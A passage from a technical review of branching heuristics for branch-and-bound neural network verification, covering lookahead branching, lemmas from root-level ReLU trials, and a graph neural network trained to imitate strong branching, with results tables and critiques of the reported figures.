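| Network | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Mean seconds, FSB | Mean seconds, lookahead | Reduction from these means | Reported speed-up |
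|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR100 | 90 | 90 | 23.34 | 19.58 | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.51 | 64.27 | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.10 | 15.08 | 21.0% | 15.4% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.77 | 16.54 | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.77 | 11.53 | 21.9% | 16.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.11 | 22.74 | 12.9% | 21.0% |

Lookahead solved two more instances out of more than 400. The reported speed-ups run from 15 to 24 per cent, but those calculated from the mean times run from 7.5 to 21.9 per cent. For ResNet and TinyImageNet, the extra instance lookahead solved in each may explain the difference. If it took several minutes, it would raise lookahead's mean and hide a larger improvement on the instances that both rules solved. This doesn't explain the difference in the three CNN rows, where both rules solved the same number of instances.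 The reported figures for CNN-B-Adv and CNN-A-Adv appear to be swapped.

Another table, which varies the number of lookahead rounds, appears to swap the CIFAR100 and ResNet rows. With five rounds, it lists a mean of 64.27 seconds for CIFAR100 and 19.58 for ResNet, the reverse of the figures above. The figures above are correct, because all 112 solved CIFAR100 instances in the overall results took about 1,840 seconds together, so 90 of them cannot have averaged 64 seconds.

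Once the swap is corrected, one round of lookahead gives most of the improvement on every network except TinyImageNet. On CIFAR100, for example, the mean time falls from 23.34 seconds with FSB to 20.40 with one round and 19.58 with five. The solved counts are the same with one, five and ten rounds. This fits the argument that the choice of split matters most at the root. But lookahead also used a different score from FSB, and possibly a different shortlist, so the gain may not come from simulating a second split.

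### Bounds that the trials yield

As with full strong branching, the trials also tighten the limits on other neurons, because the loosest limit found across a candidate's children or grandchildren holds throughout the subproblem. The limits from different candidates all hold, so the verifier can keep the tightest. If the trials of one candidate give a lower limit of −0.5 on a neuron's input and those of another give 0.1, the neuron is active, and the verifier never needs to split it.

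On NN4Sys, these facts may have mattered more than the choice of splits. Marabou with BaBSR solved 80 instances whether or not it used lookahead. It took 127 seconds on average without lookahead, 115 with it, and 148 with lookahead but without the derived facts. But on NAP, leaving out the derived facts made no difference to the number solved.

Davis and colleagues did not use the derived facts in alpha-beta-CROWN because, they argued, fixing phases this way is unsound with CROWN and alpha-CROWN, whose bounds can become looser after a split. This looseness does break part of their theorem, that the new limits are never looser than the old ones. For example, if a neuron's lower limit is −0.4 in the parent, and CROWN computes −0.6 in one child and 0.3 in the other, the combined limit is −0.6, which is looser than −0.4.

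But −0.6 is still a valid lower limit, and the verifier can keep −0.4. If both children had positive lower limits, the neuron would be active, because CROWN's bounds are always valid for the subproblem they cover. Using CROWN therefore removes the guarantee of improvement but keeps the method sound. In practice, the tighter limits may switch slopes elsewhere and worsen the bound on the output.

### Lemmas from testing every ReLU once

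Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, prove that the derived facts hold for any sound bounding method, and they use them in both alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou. Before the search begins, their procedure fixes each unstable ReLU in one phase and then in the other. Full strong branching would make the same trial splits at the root, but Davis and Wu use them only to collect facts and leave the choice of split to the verifier's existing rule.

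Each trial gets a limited amount of computation. Alpha-beta-CROWN runs a single pass of alpha-CROWN with slopes it has already optimised. Marabou runs DeepPoly, another bound propagation method, and then checks feasibility with at most 400 steps of an LP algorithm. The trials can produce three kinds of fact:

- If a phase is infeasible, the ReLU must be in the opposite phase.
- If making one ReLU active forces another to be inactive, the verifier records an implication between the two phases. The reverse implication also holds: if the second ReLU is active, the first must be inactive.
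- Combining the limits from a ReLU's two trials can tighten the limits on other neurons.

The verifier stores the implications as logical clauses. Before bounding a new subproblem, it runs a SAT solver, a program for solving logical formulas, to check whether the splits so far contradict these clauses. If they do, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing a bound. Otherwise, it fixes any further phases that the implications force.

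The implications also strengthen cuts, which here are combinations of phases that cannot occur together in a counterexample. Both verifiers already learn cuts from subproblems they have closed. Suppose a cut rules out A active, B active and C inactive together, and an implication shows that B is always active when A is. The verifier can then drop B from the cut, so the cut applies even before the verifier has split B. Whenever the search establishes a new phase for the whole problem, the verifier may repeat the trials, but only when no temporary splits are in force.

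Davis and Wu compared each verifier with and without the whole procedure. The arrows show the change when they added it.

| Verifier and benchmark | True properties proved | Mean subproblems visited | Share of time spent on trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 2.6% |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 16 → 13 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | under 0.1% |
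| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 0.2% |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 0.4% |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 2.0% |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 6.0% |

The gains in Marabou are larger and more consistent than those from lookahead branching, although the benchmarks differ. The exception is SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, where Marabou found counterexamples for 575 false properties instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute this drop to the changed search order, which can delay reaching a subproblem that contains a counterexample.

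On CNN-B-Adv, the mean number of subproblems fell by 71 per cent, but the mean time fell by only 10 per cent, from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. The logical check discarded a subproblem about 1 per cent of the time in Marabou and 2 to 7 per cent of the time in alpha-beta-CROWN. Attempts to shorten a cut succeeded over 90 per cent of the time in Marabou and 16 to 47 per cent of the time in alpha-beta-CROWN. These rates measure how often each part works, but no experiment removes one part at a time to measure how many proofs depend on it.

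The trials take little of the total time because the verifier runs them once, or a few times, instead of at every subproblem. They also weaken the case against testing every ReLU at the root, since a verifier that already runs them could use the resulting bounds to rank candidates for the first split with almost no extra computation.

### Rules in current verifiers

Davis and colleagues describe FSB as the state-of-the-art branching rule in alpha-beta-CROWN and pseudo-impact as its counterpart in Marabou. FSB has also been adopted outside alpha-beta-CROWN. The documentation for ModelVerification, a toolbox from the Intelligent Control Lab, lists a function named "branching_scores_kfsb", which appears to be a variant of FSB.

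Alpha-beta-CROWN doesn't use FSB for every problem. Its settings for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks reproduces in its documentation, turn on input splitting and select a branching method called "naive" with three candidates. For some smaller networks, according to its developers in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, it passes an exact formulation to a MIP solver. The solver then applies its own branching rules. Alpha-beta-CROWN also includes GenBaB, as Shi and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper, so it can use the BBPS score for activations other than ReLU.

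The competition reports give less detail about the other tools. In the 2025 report, the developers of the six highest-ranked tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, don't mention FSB in their descriptions. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines branch and bound with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers that records why a combination of splits failed. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, name a heuristic for input splits, ReCIPH, but none for ReLU splits. CORA, which came fourth, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

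The rankings are therefore weak evidence about branching rules. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, but it also differs from its competitors in its bounding methods, cuts and use of GPUs. Only an experiment that changes the branching rule within a single verifier can show how much FSB contributes.

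## Training a graph neural network to imitate strong branching

FSB still tests a few splits in every subproblem. A verifier can avoid these tests by using a model trained to predict which splits strong branching would select. The slow tests then happen only once, in advance, on a large sample of subproblems that provides the training data. A wrong prediction makes the search longer but cannot lead to a false proof, because splitting any unstable ReLU is valid.

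Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network (GNN) to imitate strong branching in neural network verification. A GNN computes a vector for each node of a graph from the node's own features and its neighbours' vectors.

### Earlier imitators in mixed-integer programming

MIP researchers had already trained models to imitate strong branching. In *Learning to Branch in Mixed Integer Programming*, Khalil, Le Bodic and colleagues (2016) trained a new model for each problem while the solver worked on it. The solver applied strong branching to about ten variables in each of the first 500 subproblems, and labelled a variable as good if its score was within 20 per cent of the best. A ranking algorithm then fitted a weighted sum of features that placed good variables above the others, and the solver branched on the variable with the highest sum. This method needed about 36 per cent fewer subproblems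 than pseudocost branching. Each subproblem took 18 milliseconds, compared with 68 for strong branching and 10 for pseudocosts.

Marcos Alvarez, Louveaux and Wehenkel (2017), in *A Machine Learning-Based Approximation of Strong Branching*, predicted the strong branching score itself. They trained an ensemble of decision trees once, on 100,000 examples from small random problems. With a fixed limit on subproblems, the learned rule closed 9 per cent less of the gap to the true optimum than full strong branching, in 85 per cent less time. Reliability branching did slightly better than the learned rule.

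Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced most of the hand-designed features with a graph that has a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. They trained a graph neural network to pick the variable that strong branching would pick, using 100,000 decisions for each of four types of problem. The largest set covering problems took an average of 1,490 seconds to solve with the network, compared with 1,677 with the default rule of SCIP, an open-source solver.

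That GNN relied on a GPU, while MIP solvers run on CPUs. Gupta, Gasse and colleagues say in *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch* (2020) that this severely limits its use. Smaller models may be enough. *Speeding Up MIP Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) reports competitive accuracy on CPUs with fewer than 4 per cent of the parameters of a leading GNN.

### The verified network as a graph

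The relaxation of a verification problem is an LP, so Gasse and colleagues' graph of variables and constraints could represent it. Lu and Kumar argue that Gasse and colleagues' GNN would use the graph poorly, because it treats all constraints alike and updates them all at once. The GNN also passes information from variables to constraints and back only once, so a variable receives information only from variables that share a constraint with it. In a ReLU network, those variables are at most one layer away, so a neuron in the first of several hidden layers would receive nothing from the output. More passes would fix this, but Lu and Kumar did not test their design against a GNN with more passes.

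The graph is instead the network being verified, with a node for each input, each hidden neuron and the output. Its edges are the network's connections, labelled with their weights. One node represents both a neuron's input, z, and its output, a, because the two together show how much error the relaxation introduces at that neuron.

For the CIFAR-10 Base network, the graph has 3,072 input nodes, 3,172 hidden nodes and one output node. Only about 1,300 of the hidden nodes are unstable and therefore candidates for a split. The others stay in the graph because they carry information between the candidates and the output.

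Each node has a short list of features:

| Node | Features |
|---|---|
| Input | Lower and upper limits, value in the LP solution |
| Hidden neuron | Limits l and u, bias, intercept β, LP values of z and a, dual values |
| Output | Lower and upper bounds, bias, value in the LP solution |

The intercept is β = −ul/(u − l), the height of the triangle's upper line at z = 0. β measures how loose the relaxation is at a neuron, whereas BaBSR's backup score t also accounts for how much that looseness affects the output.

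The dual values help with the second part. An LP solver computes a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the LP's minimum would change if the constraint were loosened by one unit. A large dual value on a triangle's upper line therefore means the bound depends heavily on that line.

The LP values of z and a show whether the LP solution gives a neuron the wrong output for its input. In the earlier two-neuron example, both neurons have β = 1, but the LP solution gives the wrong output only for neuron 2. The GNN receives these values as features, so it has the information needed to avoid BaBSR's mistake and choose neuron 2, though how well it uses that information depends on its training.

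None of these features requires solving another LP, because the verifier already has the LP values and dual values from the LP it solved to bound the subproblem. A verifier that uses only bound propagation wouldn't have these values. Lu and Kumar also trained a GNN without the LP features, and it did less well but still beat BaBSR.

### Why information has to flow both ways

To predict how much a split will help, the GNN needs information about how loose the relaxation is at the chosen neuron and how the split will affect later layers.

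The looseness at the neuron depends on its limits l and u, which the verifier computes from the earlier layers. The GNN therefore first updates its vectors layer by layer, from the input to the output. The effect on later layers depends on what those layers contain and how strongly they influence the output, so the GNN then updates the vectors from the output back to the input.

With only a forward pass, a first-layer neuron would have information about itself and the inputs, but none about the 1,124 hidden neurons after it in the Base network. With only a backward pass, each neuron would have information about later layers but little about the inputs that determine its range.

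Most GNNs update all their nodes at once, so information travels one edge per update. On the Base network, it would take four updates of the whole graph for information to get from the inputs to the output. Updating layer by layer carries it the same distance with only one update per node. This also saves memory, because each step needs only the vectors of two neighbouring layers.

### How the vectors are updated

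Each node has a vector of 64 numbers, which starts at zero. In the first forward pass, a small neural network turns each input node's features into its vector. The GNN then updates each hidden neuron in four steps.

1. Pass the neuron's features through a small network to get 64 numbers that describe its relaxation. If the neuron is stable, use zeros.
2. Add up the vectors of the neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to this neuron.
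3. Multiply the sum by α and, separately, by α′, then pass both results through a second small network.
4. Combine the outputs of steps 1 and 3 in a third small network, which gives the neuron's new vector.

The factors in step 3 model how a ReLU passes signals. The first factor, α, is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one, and u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper line, for an unstable one. The second factor, α′, is 1 − α for an unstable neuron and α for a stable one.

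For example, a neuron with limits of −1 and 3 has α = 0.75 and α′ = 0.25. A neuron that is active for nearly all of its range might have α = 0.99 and α′ = 0.01, whereas both are 1 for a neuron that is always active. The second factor therefore helps the GNN distinguish almost stable neurons from stable ones.

The backward pass works the same way but uses information from the next layer. It also multiplies the result of step 1 by the neuron's dual values and passes the products and the original result through another small network. This gives more weight to relaxations that matter for the final bound.

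In the backward pass, if the next layer is convolutional, the GNN also divides each neuron's weighted sum by the neuron's number of outgoing connections. This makes the results comparable between neurons with different numbers of connections. On the Base network, for example, a neuron in the interior of the first layer's grid feeds 64 neurons in the second layer, while one in a corner feeds 16.

The GNN's backward pass closely resembles the one BaBSR uses to compute λ. Bound propagation also multiplies each coefficient by a connection's weight, adds the results, and scales the sum by u/(u − l). If each vector held a single number and the small networks returned their inputs unchanged, the GNN's backward pass would reproduce BaBSR's coefficients, apart from the averaging in convolutional layers. The GNN's vectors hold 64 numbers, and it learns to combine them with information that BaBSR does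 not use.

Lu and Kumar run the forward and backward passes twice to account for the smaller effects that a split has on its own layer and earlier ones.

The published backward update has a possible weakness. It calculates a neuron's new vector from the neuron's features and the next layer, but not from its current vector, so it overwrites what the neuron received from earlier layers in the forward pass. Some of that information returns through the next layer, but mixed with information from other neurons. The general update equations in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021), an extended version of the work, also include the current vector, which would let a neuron keep this information.

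### From vectors to a decision

After the second backward pass, a scoring network turns the 64-number vector of each unstable ReLU into a single score, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. The scores only need to rank the candidates well, so they don't have to match the gains that strong branching would measure.

The GNN uses the same small networks for every hidden layer, so its number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the network being verified. The same trained GNN can therefore run on a wider or deeper network. It still depends on the bounding methods, the features and the kind of data, which Lu and Kumar assume stay the same.

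MIP researchers have to keep such a model small. Gasse and colleagues found that a GNN with more layers or longer vectors made slightly better decisions but increased the total solving time, because each decision took longer. Lu and Kumar could use a larger model, since one decision on the Base network took 0.02 seconds and bounding the two children with LPs took about 2.2 seconds. Even a GNN that took five times as long would add less than 5 per cent to the time per split. The percentage would be higher in verifiers that compute bounds faster.

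Jaeckle and colleagues also adapted the architecture to compute lower bounds. Their second GNN repeatedly adjusts the dual variables of the relaxation, using far fewer steps than the standard iterative method it replaces. They trained it directly to raise the bound rather than to imitate strong branching. Any values of these dual variables give a valid lower bound, so a poor prediction can only make the bound looser.

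### Collecting the examples

Lu and Kumar generated their training examples on the Base network. They picked 565 random images and a random wrong label for each, then searched for an ε that made each property hard enough to be useful. The search used BaBSR with a limit of 800 seconds, so most of the properties were fairly easy and a few timed out.

The 17,958 training examples came from 430 of the 565 properties, and the 5,923 validation examples came from the other 135. Each example is one subproblem with measured values of m, the relative improvement described earlier, for some of its possible splits. Using different properties for training and validation makes validation more trustworthy, because neighbouring subproblems in the same tree are very similar and would otherwise appear in both sets.

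Lu and Kumar tested about 140 candidates in each subproblem. They chose some because BaBSR rated them highly and others at random, making sure that the sample included at least 5 per cent of each layer.

Both groups are necessary. If all the candidates came from BaBSR, they would include few good splits that BaBSR scores too low, and the GNN would have little chance to learn where BaBSR's scores are wrong. If most splits achieve little, a purely random sample would contain few good ones.

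The shortlist also means the GNN imitates an incomplete form of strong branching. If BaBSR gives the best split in a subproblem a low score, strong branching will probably not test it there. The GNN can still learn to recognise such splits, because similar ones appear in the random samples from other subproblems. At run time it scores every unstable ReLU, including those a shortlist would miss.

The 23,881 examples took about 200 seconds each to generate, or roughly 1,300 hours in total, which is 55 days on a single processor core. Testing every candidate would have taken about 12,300 hours, or 17 months. Lu and Kumar also generated a separate set of 24,152 examples for handwritten digits, which took around 300 hours.

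The examples also had to come from different stages of the search, because subproblems deep in the tree have many fixed ReLUs and look different from those near the root. Lu and Kumar used two procedures:

- For a random quarter of the properties that BaBSR had solved, they ran the whole search with strong branching on the shortlist and saved every decision as an example.
- For the rest, they let a fast rule make between 0 and 10 splits, chosen at random, and then used strong branching once to produce an example. They repeated this until they had about 20 examples or the search ended.

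The fast rule makes five splits on average between examples, so 20 examples can cover about 120 splits, reaching later stages of the search without strong branching at every step. The examples also include more subproblems produced by mediocre splits than a search guided only by strong branching would, and the GNN will encounter similar subproblems when its own choices are imperfect.

The complete searches probably supplied most of the data. If about 320 of the 430 training properties gave no more than 21 examples each, they account for fewer than 7,000 of the 17,958 examples. The other 11,000 or so must have come from the remaining 110 or so properties, at about 100 each. The training set would then be less varied than its size suggests, because about a quarter of the properties supplied some 60 per cent of the examples.

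### Learning an order instead of exact scores

For MIP, Khalil and colleagues trained their model to rank variables, which they considered more suitable than the alternatives because branching depends on the order of the scores, not their values. Gasse and colleagues trained theirs to copy strong branching's choice, arguing that this is easier than learning scores or rankings.

Lu and Kumar chose a coarse ranking. They sort the tested candidates in each subproblem into ten classes according to m, and train the GNN to give a candidate in a higher class a higher score. If g_i and g_j are the GNN's scores for candidates i and j, the loss for one subproblem is

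(1/K) · Σ max(0, 1 − (g_j − g_i)),

where the sum covers all K pairs in which j belongs to a higher class than i. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better candidate's score is at least 1 higher. Otherwise the loss grows with the shortfall, so even a correctly ordered pair adds to it if the scores are too close.

Suppose three candidates have m = 0.84, 0.81 and 0.30, and each class covers a range of 0.1. The first two share a class, and the third is in a lower one. If the GNN gives them scores of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.9, the first scores only 0.3 above the third, which adds a penalty of 0.7. The second scores 1.1 above the third, which adds nothing. The average penalty over the two pairs is 0.35. The GNN ranks the first two in the wrong order, but this adds no penalty because they share a class.

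Training the GNN on an exact ranking would penalise it for misordering two neurons even when splitting either would help about equally. Lu and Kumar expected many candidates to have similar values of m, and thought that making the GNN learn their order would be unnecessary and possibly harmful. They also worried about the number of pairs, which is 9,730 for a subproblem with 140 tested candidates.

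Classes greatly reduce the number of pairs only if many candidates fall into the same few classes. With 14 candidates in each of the ten classes, 8,820 pairs would remain. The class boundaries are also arbitrary. Candidates with m = 0.799 and 0.801 may fall into different classes and form a pair, while candidates with m = 0.801 and 0.899 share a class and do not form one.

The loss also weights every pair equally, so confusing the two worst classes counts as much as confusing the two best, although only the top of the ranking affects which ReLU the verifier splits. Khalil and colleagues avoided this with their two labels, because they considered the order of poor candidates irrelevant. But two labels can't distinguish an excellent split from one that is close to it.

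Pairwise comparisons suit examples in which most candidates are untested. Testing 140 of 1,300 splits can't establish which is best, but if one tested split has a higher m than another, that comparison doesn't depend on the untested splits.

Lu and Kumar tried measures besides m, including the lower and the higher of the two children's bounds, and found that m worked best. They don't report how large the difference was.

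Each training pass through the examples took less than 400 seconds, and the GNN converged within 60 passes, so training took under seven hours. Generating the examples took about 200 times as long. Any time saving in this approach therefore has to come from generating labels faster or from reusing one trained GNN on many properties and networks.

### Falling back on BaBSR

A trained GNN sometimes chooses a poor split. The verifier can detect some of these choices without computing extra bounds, because it has to bound both children anyway and can calculate m from the results. If m is below 0.2, the verifier uses BaBSR to choose another split, bounds that split's children too, and keeps the split with the higher m.

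For example, suppose L = −1 and the GNN's split gives children with bounds of −0.9 and −0.8. Then m = 0.15, so the verifier tries BaBSR's choice. If BaBSR's split gives bounds of −0.8 and −0.7, then m = 0.25 and the verifier uses that split instead. The decision takes four LPs instead of two, still far fewer than strong branching needs.

The fallback is useful because one bad choice tends to lead to others. A split that achieves little leaves two children that closely resemble their parent, so the GNN receives almost the same features and is likely to make a similar choice. If this happens five levels in a row, the verifier has 32 subproblems nearly as hard as the original. Lu and Kumar observed that a few poor decisions early or midway through the search could greatly increase the total number of splits, while those near the end did less harm.

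They expect the problem to be worst when the chosen neuron is in a late layer and the intermediate bounds are loose. A split in the Base network's last hidden layer doesn't require new bounds for any other layer, so most of the features stay the same. The LP values may not change either. In the two-neuron example, after neuron 1 is split, the active child has the same relaxed solution as its parent, and neuron 2's features are unchanged.

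BaBSR uses a different calculation, so it may pick a neuron that the GNN missed. According to Lu and Kumar, its choice generally raises m above the threshold and changes the subproblem enough for the GNN to choose well again at the next step.

The GNN made most of the decisions, but on a few properties the verifier relied heavily on the fallback, BaBSR. On the Base network, BaBSR made an average of 6.6 per cent of the decisions for each property, but it made 65 per cent for one property. The averages for the larger Wide and Deep networks were 5.0 and 3.6 per cent.

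A fixed threshold doesn't distinguish a bad choice from a hard subproblem. If no available split has an m above 0.1, the verifier will call BaBSR even when the GNN has found the best split. If the best split has an m of 0.9 and the GNN chooses one with 0.25, the verifier will accept the worse split. Finding such mistakes would require testing more candidates.

### Updating the GNN during the search

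Each use of the fallback also compares two splits of the same subproblem. If BaBSR's choice has the higher m, the GNN should have scored that neuron above its own choice. Lu and Kumar use these cases to adjust the GNN while the verifier is working on a property, a process they call online learning. The loss is

g_GNN − g_B + γ · [m_B − m_GNN > t],

where g_GNN and g_B are the GNN's scores for its own choice and for BaBSR's, and m_GNN and m_B are the measured improvements. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Lu and Kumar set γ = 1 and t = 0.1.

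Reducing the first two terms lowers the score of the GNN's choice relative to BaBSR's. Each update is a single small gradient step, which the verifier takes only after the GNN has made the same failed decision at least twice. These limits keep one unusual subproblem from disrupting what the GNN learned from nearly 18,000 others.

Lu and Kumar say that the last term amplifies the loss when BaBSR's split is much better. As printed, however, the term has zero gradient and can't affect the update, because both values of m come from bounds that the verifier has already computed and don't depend on the GNN's parameters. Multiplying the score difference by a larger number in such cases would have the intended effect.

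The online examples take almost no extra computation, but they cover only a narrow set of mistakes. The verifier collects an example only when the GNN's split falls below the threshold and BaBSR's does better. The examples never include a good split that both the GNN and BaBSR missed, because the verifier doesn't run strong branching during the search.

Khalil and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch for each problem. Across 57 problems, the models' rankings of the features by importance had an average correlation of only 0.16. Those problems came from many different applications, whereas properties of one neural network share the same weights and differ mainly in the image, the label and ε. Lu and Kumar could therefore start every property with the same trained GNN and make only small corrections to it.

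## How well the imitation worked

Lu and Kumar first checked the GNN's choices against strong branching on the subproblems they had recorded. They then ran complete searches with the GNN and compared the results with BaBSR's. At the time, verifiers solved an LP for every subproblem on a CPU. Two papers from 2021 repeated the comparison using bounds that were faster to compute, and one of them found that an untrained rule did better.

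### Agreement with the teacher

The GNN made a correct choice in 85.8 per cent of the training examples and 83.1 per cent of the validation examples. The gap is small, so the GNN had generalized beyond the subproblems it trained on. A second GNN, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, scored 86.5 per cent in training and 83.1 per cent in validation.

Lu and Kumar counted a choice as correct if its relative improvement m was above 0.9, because several splits are often about equally good. Taken literally, this threshold is odd, because a split with m above 0.9 brings its two children, on average, more than nine-tenths of the way to a proof, and many subproblems of a hard property probably have no such split. If the GNN found one 83 per cent of the time, its searches should have been much shorter than the hundreds of branches they took. Perhaps Lu and Kumar scaled m so that the best tested split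 in each subproblem had a value of 1, but they don't mention this in the paper.

The percentages also cover only the candidates that strong branching had tested, whereas during a search the GNN chooses among all the unstable ReLUs. An accuracy of 83 per cent does not determine the size of the search tree, because a bad choice near the root adds far more subproblems than one near the bottom.

### Results on the Base network

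The main test used 1,666 properties of the Base network, with a limit of one hour each. BaBSR solved the 467 easy ones within 800 seconds and the 773 medium ones within 2,400 seconds. On the 426 hard ones, it took longer or ran out of time. The GNN and BaBSR used the same LP bounds and differed only in how they chose splits. The test also ran Gurobi, a commercial MIP solver, on an exact formulation of each property.

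| Method | Easy: seconds | Easy: branches | Medium: seconds | Medium: branches | Hard: seconds | Hard: branches | Hard: unfinished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BaBSR | 545 | 579 | 1,370 | 1,405 | 3,128 | 2,494 | 41% |
| MIP solver | 1,499 | – | 2,241 | – | 2,251 | – | 46% |
| GNN | 273 | 286 | 592 | 583 | 1,577 | 995 | 22% |
| GNN with online learning | 209 | 253 | 556 | 502 | 1,369 | 814 | 18% |

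The times are averages over all properties, while the branch counts cover only properties that every method solved. The table omits the MIP solver's branch counts because they are not comparable. On Wide properties that the solver failed to finish, for example, its count ranged from 1 to 7,479, possibly because the time it spent on cuts before branching varied.

The GNN needed 51 per cent fewer branches than BaBSR on easy properties, 58 per cent fewer on medium ones and 60 per cent fewer on hard ones, although it was trained mostly on easy properties. This reduction would be far too small to offset the time full strong branching takes, but the GNN took only 0.02 seconds per decision. On easy properties, both methods spent about 0.95 seconds per branch, so the GNN reduced the total time by almost as much as the number of branches.

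The speedup on a typical property was larger than these averages show. The geometric mean time, which is less affected by a few very slow cases, fell from 472 to 181 seconds on easy properties and from 1,304 to 413 seconds on medium ones.

Online learning, which adjusts the GNN during the search, helped less consistently. It cut the average time by 23 per cent on easy properties, 6 per cent on medium ones and 13 per cent on hard ones. It was faster than the fixed GNN on 60 per cent of the properties.

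### How the choice of properties affects the comparison

The selection of test properties probably exaggerates the GNN's lead. Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find an ε that made each property difficult, then grouped the properties by BaBSR's time. The hard group therefore includes some properties on which BaBSR happened to make poor branching choices. A different rule would tend to do better on those even if it were no better overall.

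The MIP solver's results show this effect. The solver took almost three times as long as BaBSR on easy properties but 28 per cent less time on hard ones, although it left slightly more of the hard ones unfinished. Its average time barely changed between the medium and hard groups, so properties that were hard for BaBSR were not necessarily hard for another method.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 800-second ceiling on the easy group favours BaBSR, because any property that bad luck pushed past the ceiling was placed in another group. The GNN still halved the average time in the easy group.

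To check the strength of the baseline, BaBSR, Lu and Kumar ran Neurify, which ranks ReLUs by gradients, on 200 digit properties. Neurify failed to finish 183 of them within two minutes. This comparison has a similar problem, because the properties were the 200 that BaBSR had solved fastest, all in under a minute.

### Larger networks

The GNN trained on Base also worked on the Wide and Deep networks without retraining. The test had 300 properties for Wide and 250 for Deep, with a limit of two hours per property. On Wide, the average time fell from 4,137 seconds with BaBSR to 2,368 with the GNN, and the number of branches fell from 843 to 387. On Deep, the time fell from 4,016 to 2,309 seconds and the branches from 417 to 209. Each decision took 0.03 seconds on Wide and 0.08 on Deep, less than a hundredth of the time it takes to solve a single LP.

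The GNN left 12.7 per cent of the Wide properties and 4.8 per cent of the Deep ones unfinished. By the figures that Jaeckle and colleagues later printed, this was an improvement on BaBSR, which left 20.1 per cent and 9.2 per cent unfinished. Lu and Kumar list BaBSR's rate as zero on both networks, which is almost certainly a mistake. They report in their appendix that BaBSR ran out of time on 11 per cent of a random sample from each network, and Jaeckle and colleagues, who include both Lu and Kumar, printed the same average times with the higher rates.

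The verifier also relied less on the fallback to BaBSR on Wide and Deep than on Base. The fallback made at most 27 per cent of the decisions on any one property on Wide and 29 per cent on Deep, compared with 65 per cent on Base.

### Removing the LP features

Lu and Kumar compared the GNN trained without LP features with the original on 260 Base properties.

| Group | BaBSR branches | GNN branches | Branches without LP features | Share of the reduction kept |
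|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 641 | 319 | 441 | 62% |
| Medium | 1,504 | 529 | 721 | 80% |
| Hard | 1,931 | 773 | 968 | 83% |

The smaller feature set kept most of the benefit, particularly on harder properties. The original GNN was still faster in every group. On hard properties, it took an average of 1,026 seconds, compared with 1,341 without the LP features and 2,467 with BaBSR.

### Handwritten digits

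Lu and Kumar trained the MNIST GNN on a small network with 1,226 ReLUs, then tested it on 100 properties of that network and 100 properties of each of two larger networks. The time limit was 30 minutes on the small network and an hour on the larger ones.

| Method | Small: seconds | Small: branches | Wide: seconds | Wide: branches | Deep: seconds | Deep: branches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
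| BaBSR | 878 | 2,659 | 1,888 | 400 | 1,895 | 212 |
| MIP solver | 411 | – | 3,567 | – | 3,438 | – |
| GNN | 623 | 1,550 | 1,526 | 323 | 1,189 | 144 |
| GNN with online learning | 547 | 1,363 | 1,133 | 284 | 1,121 | 140 |

On the small network, the general-purpose MIP solver solved every property and was the fastest method, so a better branching rule for LP-based branch and bound was of little use there. On the larger networks, the MIP solver ran out of time on 99 per cent of the Wide properties and 83 per cent of the Deep ones.

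The GNN also transferred to larger networks less successfully than it had on CIFAR-10. It cut the number of branches by 42 per cent on the small network, but by only 19 per cent on Wide and 32 per cent on Deep. The fallback made 11.6 per cent of the decisions on Wide, compared with 3.8 per cent on the small network, which suggests the GNN chose badly more often on Wide. Online learning also helped most on Wide, cutting the average time by another 26 per cent.

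The GNN trained on CIFAR-10 did not transfer to MNIST. Lu and Kumar ran it on 20 random properties of the small MNIST network, and BaBSR did better on all 20. They had expected this because the images are very different. If the fallback was on, it didn't prevent these losses, perhaps because many of the GNN's splits were mediocre but still above the fallback's threshold.

### What the training cost

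Users of a verifier therefore need a new set of examples for each kind of data, and the GNN has to save enough time to justify producing them. Across the 2,216 CIFAR-10 test properties, it saved about 650 hours compared with BaBSR. Generating its examples took about 1,300 hours, so users would have to run the GNN on roughly twice as many properties to save that much time.

Jaeckle and colleagues report much less computing time for what appears to be the same data. They put it at less than 24 hours on ten processors, or at most 240 processor-hours. On that estimate, the GNN had already saved more time than it required. Either way, training makes sense only for someone who expects to verify hundreds or thousands of similar properties.

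### The missing comparison with strong branching

Lu and Kumar describe the GNN's decisions as similar in quality to strong branching's, but they report no tree sizes for strong branching, so the experiments show only how much smaller the GNN's trees are than BaBSR's. Where the GNN needed 583 branches, the imitation was nearly perfect if strong branching would have needed 500, but it lost most of the possible gain if strong branching would have needed 50.

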